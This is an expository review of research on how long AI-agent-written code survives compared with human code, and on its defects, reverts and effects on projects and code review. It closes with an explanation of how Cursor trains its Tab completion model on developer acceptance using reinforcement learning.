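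AI explains the timing of the fall in moved lines less well. Their share fell by about 17% in both 2022 and 2023, although the assumed use of Copilot at least tripled between those years. If 10% of developers had used Copilot in 2022 and all of them had stopped moving code, the share would have fallen by only about a tenth, unless those developers also wrote much more code of other kinds. Something else probably contributed to the fall in 2022.

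The share of moved lines may have fallen because the mix of code GitClear analysed changed. Its data comes from customers and selected open-source projects, and the number of lines analysed grew between reports. New projects add a lot of code and have little old code to reorganise, so a larger share of young companies in the sample would lower the share of moved lines even if nobody changed how they work. Layoffs, deadlines and new working practices could have similar effects.

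It is also plausible that AI caused some of the change. Harding and Kloster point out that the assistants of 2023 constantly suggested new code but never suggested moving or deleting any. Developers could repeat existing code with one keystroke but had to think about how to reorganise it. The assistants' makers tuned them to offer what developers were most likely to accept, while maintainers want as little code as possible to read.

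This explanation applies less directly to agents, which can move and delete code. Yet the share of moved lines kept falling as agents spread. Agents may tend to write new code, as Harding told LeadDev, but GitClear's counting method could also contribute to the decline. If an agent slightly rewrites a function while moving it to another file, GitClear doesn't count the altered lines as moved.

GitClear has a commercial interest in these results. Its first report recommends that managers use tools such as GitClear to detect problematic code, and GitKraken's account of the developer-weeks from late 2025 repeatedly advertises its own measurement product. The figures may still be correct. GitClear has also published findings favourable to AI, and Harding acknowledges that the company's earlier work was closer to the sceptics' view. Both good and bad news about AI can help sell measurement, but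 a company that sells it has little reason to conclude that its measures are useless to managers.

GitClear now says on its sales page, *A Field Report for VPs of Engineering*, that it can classify every merged line as AI-assisted or human-written. If the labels are accurate, GitClear could compare the churn of both kinds of line within the same project and month, which would remove many of these alternative explanations. Studies of line survival already make such comparisons using public commit records.

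## How long merged AI code lasts before it is changed

GitClear's reports of rising churn raised the concern that projects merge AI-generated code quickly and soon rewrite it. Researchers have since tracked individual lines of agent-attributed and human code in public projects to see which change first. Some found that agent code lasts longer, others that it lasts about as long or changes sooner. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how they measured. The most thorough comparison found no reliable sign that agent code is short-lived, and found that code from GitHub Copilot's agent lasts longer than human code in the same projects.

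### How survival analysis works for code

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying how long it takes for an event to happen. For code, this is usually the time from when the pull request containing a line is merged until a later commit changes or deletes that line.

Many lines are still unchanged when the researchers stop watching. Statisticians call these lines censored, because all anyone knows is that they lasted at least that long. Suppose researchers follow ten lines of the web shop's code, which developers merged on different dates:

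| Days since merge | Unchanged lines under observation | What happens | Estimated share still unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | A developer changes 2 lines | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | The study ends for 4 recently merged lines | 80% |
| 30 | 4 | A developer changes 1 line | 60% |

On day 30, one of the four remaining lines changes, so the estimate falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. The general formula is:

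S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The product has one factor for each time, up to t, at which lines change. In each factor, n is the number of unchanged lines still under observation and d is the number that change. In the example, S(30) = (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.60. Plotting S against time gives a survival curve, also called a Kaplan–Meier curve. The four lines that left the study early make simpler calculations wrong. Counting them as unchanged would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 50%.

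Researchers usually compare two groups with a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line which has lasted until a given day changes on that day. If 1 in 1,000 such human-written lines changes and the hazard ratio for agent code is 0.8, then 0.8 in 1,000 agent-written lines change. A ratio below 1 means that agent code changes later than human code. Each ratio comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data. If the range includes 1, the difference isn't statistically significant.

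Developers may change code that has nothing wrong with it, for example to add a delivery date to a shop's order function. Unchanged code can still contain faults, such as the lasting issues that Liu and colleagues found with static analysis. To learn whether short-lived code is bad, researchers also have to find out why people changed it.

### Agent and human lines in the same projects

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether agent code is disposable. They used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025, and chose established projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. For their main analysis, they followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, so they could observe every line for at least five months.

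The researchers divided the agents into two groups. They call Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex supervised assistants, because a developer normally starts each task and reviews the result. The other group contains only Devin, which its vendor presents as an autonomous engineer that takes whole tasks from a team. The groups reflect how vendors offer the tools, not how closely anyone supervised a particular pull request. In a manual check of 325 agent pull requests, the agent had made substantive changes in 89%, and a person had also made substantive changes in about a fifth of the 325.

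The main analysis leaves out third-party code and files that software generates automatically, because projects often replace every line in such files at once, which would distort the comparison. These files contained 34.1% of the human lines but less than 4% of the lines from either group of agents.

A few very large pull requests can also distort the result. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody ever changes them.

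| How to count | Calculation | Share of human code that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 10,000 of 10,990 lines | 91% |
| Every pull request counts equally | 1 of 100 pull requests | 1% |

Both figures are correct, but the first mainly describes one large contribution and the second describes a typical one. The researchers wanted to know about typical contributions, so they gave each pull request equal weight in their main analysis. They also report the results without weighting:

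| Author of the code | Hazard ratio, pull requests weighted equally | Hazard ratio, no weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) | 0.91 (0.69–1.20) |
| Supervised assistants | 0.76 (0.65–0.87) | 0.80 (0.60–1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) | 1.06 (0.65–1.71) |

These ratios compare agent lines only with human lines in the same project. With each pull request weighted equally, a line from a supervised assistant was 24% less likely than a human line to change at any given moment, while Devin's code didn't differ significantly from human code. Without weighting, none of the differences was significant. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed, again with equal weighting.

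The difference took months to appear. Within 14 days of the merge, 8.3% of lines from supervised assistants, 12.0% of Devin's lines and 9.6% of human lines had changed. The hazard ratio for all agents together was 1.01 over these two weeks and 0.65 after day 90. GitClear also uses a 14-day window, but its churn rates aren't comparable with these shares, which are measured from the merge and include any edit to a line.

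Timing may explain some of the later difference. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for the supervised assistants' pull requests and 9 April for those from people and Devin. Among pull requests merged from mid-May onwards, Devin's code also lasted longer than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.61. When the researchers compared code only within the same project and month, the supervised assistants' ratio was 0.96, close to no difference. This estimate is imprecise because few projects had both kinds of code merged in the same month.

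People change test code later than other code, and tests contained 35.6% of the supervised assistants' lines but only 24.1% of the human lines. Adjusting for the kind of file and each file's history raised the supervised assistants' hazard ratio from 0.76 to 0.81.

The researchers also tried to predict which files containing agent code would change again. A model given only each file's size and number of recent changes scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that used the words in the code did worse, scoring 0.70. Whether code stays unchanged therefore seems to depend heavily on how often its file is edited, which makes survival a weak measure of quality.

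### Studies that found more or fewer repairs

*Will It Survive?* describes a less favourable result from Popescu and colleagues, who studied Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. They took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether its lines were still there after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any agent, but the differences were small.

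*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects where agents contributed regularly, from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent lines were not changed significantly sooner or later than human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, 0.85–1.45). The raw survival rate was higher for agent lines (75.8%) than for human lines (65.6%), but agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change.

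The researchers classified the commits that changed these lines by purpose, using rules and, for unclear cases, a language model. Agent lines received corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than human lines. The absolute gap is small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines, compared with 2.7% of human lines. A second statistical model, which accounts for lines that had already been changed for another reason, put the difference in corrective changes at 46%.

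Static analysis also showed worse results for agent commits than for human commits. Per line of source code, agent commits introduced 1.14 times as many security findings and 1.51 times as many severe ones. In files that list third-party packages, they introduced 1.10 times as many findings about vulnerable packages per changed line.

The results varied greatly between projects. Xia and Miller found that the hazard ratio for agent code was about 6% higher on average for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Skipping review could leave more problems to fix later, but projects that skip it may also differ in other ways. Together, the six project characteristics they examined, including the review rate, explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

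Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether another pull request fixed a problem in the same file within 30 days of a merge. They found verified fixes after 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones. Across 218 projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. The study compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects, and collected every later commit to these files through January 2026.

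| Later commits | Agent-created files | Human-created files |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| New features | 336 (21.8%) | 256 (15.1%) |
| Bug fixes | 181 (11.7%) | 284 (16.8%) |
| Made by people | 83.2% | 93.0% |

In the first month, agent-created files received about half as many commits as human-created ones. The gap then narrowed, and over the whole period it was 9%. Agent-created files also received 36% fewer bug fixes. Sawada and colleagues warn that a file with few changes isn't necessarily high quality, because developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or the product may rarely use the file.

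These repair counts measure different things. Xia and Miller followed individual lines, so a fix elsewhere in the same file didn't count. Sawada and colleagues counted every commit to a file, including fixes to lines someone else added later. They also left out Codex, because its commits don't show whether the agent or a developer made them.

### Reverts and security patterns by agent

A revert undoes an earlier change, so it is a stronger sign of trouble than an edit. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared revert rates for the five agents in AIDev within 90 days of the merge:

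| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted | Odds compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human rate. All the rates may be overstated, because the method looks for commits that mention a revert in their message and touch the file the pull request changed most. Such a commit might undo someone else's change to that file.

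The low rate for Codex may also reflect the projects it worked in. The human pull requests came from 810 projects, and agents opened only 9,750 of their 33,596 pull requests in those projects. So at least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests in the table come from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. If those projects rarely revert anything, Codex will have a low rate regardless of the quality of its code.

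Kraishan also measured churn, but counted later commits to a pull request's most-changed file within 90 days, per 100 lines that the pull request changed. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. This difference is largely a result of size, since the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52. With three later commits to each file, pull requests of these sizes would score 0.6 and 5.8. Before the adjustment for size, files changed by Claude Code received only slightly fewer later commits than those changed by people.

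Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns linked to eight classes of security weakness (CWEs). At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Agents were less likely to add hardcoded passwords or keys (0.9% against 2.2%) and code that runs text as a program (0.2% against 0.8%). No class was significantly more common in agent code overall. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, which may reflect pull request size, since larger pull requests have more lines where a pattern can occur. Xia and Miller's higher rates for agents don't directly contradict these results, because they counted findings per line, used a different tool and studied mostly later code.

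All these comparisons cover only code that someone chose to merge, and maintainers were much more selective with some agents than others. Kraishan's figures imply that by the time AIDev's data collection ended, projects had merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests, 54% of Devin's, 76% of those by people and 83% of Codex's. Copilot's pull requests also received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. Copilot's merged code may last longer partly because reviewers had already rejected or repaired the weaker work. The 83% for Codex may leave out bad attempts that its users discarded, because they normally review the code before opening a pull request.

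### How measurement choices change the answer

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab returned to the same 215 projects in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to find out how much of the disagreement came from measurement. They identified nine choices that researchers have to make, and changed each one while keeping the data the same:

| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| How to follow a line | Following line numbers instead of the lines themselves roughly doubled the number of recorded changes |
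| Which files to include | Third-party and generated files raised the share of human lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5% |
| What to count | Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 per line, 1.19 per pull request and 1.56 per block of lines |
| What counts as a change | 18.8% of edits to a line's content changed only its spacing |
| How to determine the reason | Keyword rules found that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but language models didn't |
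| Whether to compare within projects | Devin's ratio was 0.90 across all projects and 1.06 within projects |
| How to calculate uncertainty | The number of analyses in which Devin's code changed significantly sooner fell from 15 of 22 to 3 |
| How long to follow the code | Requiring eight months of follow-up moved Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 |
| How to identify who made a change | Counting co-author lines lowered the share of changes credited to people from 87.7% to 83.7% |

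Some ways of measuring how long code lasts are more accurate than others. If someone adds a line at the top of a file, every line below it gets a new number, so a method that tracks lines by their number records changes that never happened. In a manual check, only 35.9% of the changes recorded this way were real, compared with 98.7% when the researchers followed each line through moves and renames.

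Other choices, such as whether to include one very large pull request, have no single right answer. A Devin pull request in the pdfme project added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and hardly any of them changed. Leaving out only this pull request raises Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Requiring eight months of follow-up also excludes it, because it was merged too late, and this exclusion explains most of the apparent effect of following code for longer.

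One commit in another project, lingo.dev, shows two of the problems. It mainly restyles 128 lines that Devin wrote so that they pass an automatic style check. Counting every edit gives 128 changes to Devin's code, while counting only edits that alter the code's structure gives 17. A keyword rule also classifies the commit as a bug fix because its message begins with "fix".

Whether Devin's code appears to change sooner depends on how uncertainty is calculated. Ordinary statistical formulas treat each of the 644,177 lines in this analysis as an independent observation. But one commit can rewrite hundreds of lines in a project, so those lines behave more like a single observation. Ignoring this made the confidence interval for Devin's code about 50 times too narrow. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, most of the significant results for Devin disappeared.

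To see how the choices work in combination, they ran 88 analyses, 44 for each group of agents:

| | Agent code lasts longer | No significant difference | Agent code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

So many analyses will produce some significant results by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. The shuffled data rarely produced as many results in favour of the supervised assistants as the real data. Devin's code changed sooner in a few cases, but no more than chance would produce.

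They also applied the designs of the five earlier studies to their own data, as closely as the data allowed:

| Study | Published result | Same design on the shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | No overall difference, but more corrective changes to agent code | No overall difference; the result for corrective changes depends on how commits are classified |
| Popescu and colleagues | Human commits outlast those of every agent | Human lines outlast those of Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, but not Codex or Copilot |
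| Sawada and colleagues | People make 83% of later commits to agent-created files | People make 88% |
| Kraishan | Copilot and Claude Code have less churn than people | Copilot and Codex have slightly less |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | More fixes after agent pull requests | No significant difference, but this test counted any change |

The differences Popescu and colleagues found between agents and people largely disappear when agent code is compared only with human code in the same project, except that Copilot's code lasts longer. The last row can't confirm or refute the original finding, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only verified fixes.

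### Findings that hold under every choice

The hazard ratio for supervised assistants was below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses, and the other two both used blocks of lines and the inaccurate line-number method. Most of the effect comes from Copilot, whose ratio within projects was 0.65 (0.46–0.95). Cursor and Claude Code contributed only 44 and 31 pull requests, too few to establish whether their ratios are below 1. Cursor's ratio was 1.81 in Rahman and colleagues' first study, which weighted pull requests equally, and 0.38 in the second, which weighted lines equally.

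None of the analysis choices produced reliable evidence that Devin's code changes sooner than human code, but the two may still differ. Only 31 projects contained both, so the researchers could have detected a difference within projects only if one kind of code changed about three times as fast as the other.

People made most of the later changes to agent code under every definition the researchers tried, and 87.7% of the commits in their main count. When an agent made a change, it was nearly always the agent that had written the code. This explains how Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could find that the same agent made 69.6% of the verified fixes, while Sawada and colleagues found that people did most of the maintenance. The balance may be shifting, since agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's more recent data, which comes from projects that use agents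 regularly.

When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. Of the 20 such commits that the researchers read, 14 continued the same task or started the next one in a series. A team whose agent builds a feature in several small pull requests will therefore see more early changes than one that merges the whole feature at once, even if the finished code is the same.

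It is still unclear whether agent code needs more repairs than human code. After correcting for classification errors, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that about 24% of the commits that changed code were corrective, whether the code came from supervised assistants, Devin or people. But its repeat of Xia and Miller's analysis gave agent code a corrective hazard ratio of 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, neither of which was significant. The second figure is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, so the new analysis doesn't rule out their finding. The two studies also cover different periods. All the code in the first was merged before August 2025, while the second includes code from agents released up to May 2026.

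## Effects on maintenance and defects in whole projects

Line-by-line comparisons of agent and human code don't account for the total amount of code a team has to maintain. If AI helps the team write much more code, total faults can rise even when each line is as good as before. Research on whole projects and companies has found larger codebases, more warnings and overloaded code review, but no sudden rise in the share of changes that go wrong.

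### Defects per line and total defects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the team behind the web shop writes 10,000 lines a month, with two faults in every 1,000 lines, and has time to fix 20 faults a month. An assistant then doubles the team's output.

| | No assistant | Assistant, same quality | Assistant, better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines a month | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
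| New faults a month | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Faults fixed a month | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unfixed faults added in a year | 0 | 240 | 120 |

In the last column, the code has a quarter fewer faults per line, but the team ends the year with 120 more unfixed faults. When output doubles, the fault rate has to halve to keep the number of new faults the same. The team could also avoid the backlog by fixing faults faster, and the assistant may help with that.

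The fault rate is the right measure of whether AI writes worse code, but the total number of faults matters more to maintainers, who have to find and fix them. Sandoval and colleagues found the same gap in their user study, with many more severe weaknesses in total but barely more per function. The total can also mislead, because it ignores what the extra code does, and a team can lower it just by writing less.

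### Cursor in 806 open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied what happened to open-source projects after they adopted the code editor Cursor. Developers can save instructions for Cursor in a project file, and the researchers dated adoption from the first commit of such a file. They found 806 projects with at least ten GitHub stars that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors.

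A growing project gains code and warnings whether or not it uses Cursor, so comparing it before and after adoption doesn't isolate Cursor's effect. The researchers selected 1,380 projects that had no Cursor files but used the same programming languages as the adopters and had similar histories of activity. They used these projects and the adopters' earlier months to estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor.

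For example, if warnings rise from 100 to 150 in an adopting project and from 100 to 115 in similar projects, the estimated effect is 150 ÷ 115, or an increase of about 30%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without adoption, the adopting projects would have changed in the same way as the comparison projects. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

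The estimates below are averages over the months after adoption:

| Measure | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits a month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added a month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings in the project | +30.3% | Yes |
| Complexity of the project's code | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

Complexity here is a score from the static analyser SonarQube that estimates how hard code is to understand. The paper's discussion section gives the increase as 25%, which doesn't match its results table.

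Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was no longer significant after two months. Warnings and code complexity stayed higher.

Both measures are totals for the whole project, so they grow as code is added. When He and colleagues accounted for codebase size in a second analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The rise in warnings therefore resembles the web shop example, where the team has more faults because it has more code. The 9% difference suggests that code written with Cursor was also somewhat more complex.

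The second analysis also suggests that complexity and warnings slow later work, but not enough to explain why the gain in speed disappeared. The researchers estimate that cancelling the gain would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects did keep adding code faster in months when someone was still editing the Cursor instructions. The brief gain is therefore weak evidence that poor code stalled these projects.

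Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. This supports the idea that Cursor caused the increase. Another explanation is that developers adopted Cursor just as they began a large new feature, and would have added a burst of code and warnings in any editor. Matching projects on past activity can't rule this out, because it doesn't show what developers were planning.

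Developers in the comparison projects may also have used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice at the time. Its data ends in August 2025, before the current generation of agents was released.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technical head set a public target for engineers to merge twice as many pull requests each within twelve months, with the help of AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

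| | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The median pull request also grew, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase. AI may not account for all of it. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times. Stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

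This gain grew with time, unlike the one in the Cursor projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Developers may find AI less useful for maintaining old code than for writing new code, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers mostly responded by approving more changes without comment, and the company moved much of the checking to AI.

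He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though they also report that it fell from 91% to 85%. Even an unchanged merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, because approval had become easier to get.

Reverts are more informative. The researchers estimate that an individual developer's reverts rose by 40% while their total pull requests rose by 80%, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell by about a fifth. The company could truthfully report that a smaller share of its changes were reverts while its developers spent more time reverting changes.

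Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6 times, while pull requests for new features rose 2.1 times. This could mean that AI was creating more bugs, or that developers had time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They classified the pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which may have affected the count.

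To look for faults in the new code, the researchers checked how often developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging a pull request. Developers did this 5.3 percentage points more often after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as one it attributes to AI than after merging an unlabelled one. The researchers compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size.

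Developers opened more bug fixes after merging AI-labelled work. The AI code may have needed more repairs, or the developers may simply have been busier. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers ran a placebo test, which repeats a comparison on an outcome that the suspected cause shouldn't affect. They used new features, because a fault in merged code gives a developer a reason to open more bug fixes but not more new features. Developers were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to open a new feature after merging AI-labelled work, so the increase in fixes was mostly part of a general increase in activity.

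The paper reports a remaining difference of 0.3 points, although subtracting the two published figures gives 0.5. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.78). By a rough calculation from that p-value, the data are still compatible with about two extra fixes per 100 AI-labelled pull requests.

The test is also imprecise because it counts any bug fix by the same author in the same repository, even one unrelated to the merged code. Such fixes followed about 45% of pull requests. The test also misses fixes by other developers and faults that surface later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a stricter test that counted only verified fixes, and they did find more of them after agent pull requests.

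He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a slower decline. Their measures don't cover failures in the running product or how hard the code will be to change.

### When another developer extends the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for someone else to change. Of their 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java application for finding recipes, about half of them using AI. In the second, the 75 other participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

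| Result of the second phase | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending unassisted code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average code quality score (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences was significant. The confidence interval for completion time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the result is compatible with both a large gain in speed and a slowdown of about a fifth.

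The researchers calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With only 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The trial is good evidence against a very large maintenance penalty for this kind of task, but it can't show that the penalty is zero.

The quality score comes from CodeScene, a company that sells code analysis and employs the first author. The score covers the entire application, which started with about 2,500 lines. The median participant in the second phase added fewer than 100 lines, so even a poor addition would barely change the average.

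Individual code smells varied more. Participants made an already complex method worse in 55% of the solutions that built on AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the others. They also removed complex methods more often from AI-assisted code (20% against 9%), but participants extending unassisted code more often introduced the smell of passing around too many simple values.

Random assignment in the second phase should have kept more skilled developers from systematically ending up with one kind of code. The first phase wasn't random, because the researchers let people who preferred AI use it. The AI group included more Java beginners. Borg and colleagues adjusted for experience in part of their analysis, but other differences may remain.

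Only a third of those assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If some gave up because the code they received was too hard to extend, their difficulties don't appear in the results. Many completion times are also self-reported estimates, because nearly half of all participants took breaks.

In the first phase, the median participant with AI added 123 lines of code, compared with 166 without AI. A few participants with AI added far more, which raised their group's average to 643 lines, compared with 216 without AI. One submission added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, and made the application more than five times as large. It had the second-highest quality score in the first phase. The average quality score can therefore improve even when the next developer has much more code to read.

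In GitHub's own 2024 trial, 202 experienced developers wrote part of a web server, half of them with Copilot. Those with Copilot were 56% more likely to pass all ten tests. Developers who reviewed the code without knowing how it was written rated the Copilot group's work about 2–4% better on readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness.

The software developer Dan Cîmpianu objected that the task was a routine exercise of a kind that appears many times in models' training data. He also pointed out that the "errors" GitHub counted in the review were problems of style and clarity, not faults that would stop the program from working. The reported improvements in quality were small, and nobody had to extend the code afterwards.

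Two other experiments that Borg and colleagues summarise had mixed results. At ANZ Bank, about 100 participants solved short Python problems over six weeks, and their code had fewer bugs and smells when they used Copilot. The other experiment, with 4,867 developers at three companies, measured quality only by how often the software built successfully. The success rate was significantly lower with Copilot at one company, Accenture, but there was no difference when the researchers combined the data from all three.

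These experiments mostly tested assistants from 2024 or earlier. Borg and colleagues saw no autonomous agent do the whole task, and each solution passed to a new developer only once. Complexity in the Cursor projects built up over months of work, so the two results don't conflict.

### Delivery stability in surveys and build records

Faulty changes can also disrupt a team's releases. DORA, a research group at Google, asks about this in its yearly survey of people who work in software. DORA calls problems with the quality and reliability of releases "instability", according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*.

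AI use was linked to more instability in both 2024 and 2025, and to slower delivery in 2024 but faster delivery in 2025, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). LeadDev reports the 2024 result as 7.2% more instability for every 25% increase in AI use. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) collected its answers in June and July 2025, so they predate the newest agents.

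DORA's estimates compare two people with the same traits, working environment and processes. In the passage that RedMonk quotes, the person who uses more AI reports more instability but also higher code quality. Both can be true, because a team that releases twice as many changes will have more failures to deal with even if each change is slightly less likely to fail.

Google Cloud (2025) similarly argues that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. Companies in a hurry may both use more AI and skip checks, and teams whose releases already go badly may turn to AI for help. DORA can adjust for differences it measured, but not for every difference of this kind.

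The answers are also self-reported, not counts of failures. Someone who likes AI may rate their own code generously but be more critical of releases, which depend on the whole team. Since 90% of respondents used AI at work, the survey mostly compares heavy users with light users. A correlation therefore can't support LeadDev's claim that additional AI use "creates" instability. The survey does show that heavier users kept reporting unstable releases even after the link between AI use and slower delivery had reversed.

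Build records don't rely on self-reporting. CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code whenever developers change it. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, describes CircleCI's first report of 2026, which covers 28 million runs of this process. On projects' main versions, 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and teams took an average of 72 minutes to recover from a failure.

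By August 2026, the success rate had recovered from that low and developers were repairing broken main versions sooner, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026). These figures don't separate AI code from human code, so they can't show that AI caused the decline or the recovery. A failed run can also be useful, because the tests may have caught a fault before it reached users. The recovery suggests that teams can adapt to more code, but most still weren't delivering software any faster, and unfinished work was growing.

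## Acceptance as a training reward

Some companies train their models on acceptance as well as measuring it. The code editor Cursor does this with Tab, its completion model. When a developer accepts a suggestion, training makes similar ones more likely. The reward Cursor describes doesn't depend on whether the code is secure, so training on it can make suggestions safer only if developers accept insecure ones less often than secure ones. No published study appears to have measured how this training affects vulnerabilities.

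### How a keypress changes the model

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the method in September 2025. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and an algorithm makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. Tab runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Training repeats five steps:

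1. The model shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
2. The editor records whether the developer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab.
3. The training software converts the response into a reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the average reward.
5. Cursor deploys the new version to its users and collects their responses.

In Jackson and colleagues' example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

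0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the model's ability to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

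The fourth step uses a policy gradient, a method for working out how to change the weights:

∇J = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the code given to the model, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability of that action, R is the reward and J is the average reward. ∇ stands for the direction and rate of change as the weights vary. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make each action more likely, in proportion to its reward. A negative reward makes the action less likely.

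Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and shows its suggestion with probability 1 / (1 + e^−w). When w is 0, this probability is 50% and its logarithm rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of w. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 0.75, an acceptance raises w by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375.

| Response | Reward | Change in w | Chance of showing it next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.75 | +0.0375 | 50.9% |
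| Rejected | −0.25 | −0.0125 | 49.7% |
| Nothing shown | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
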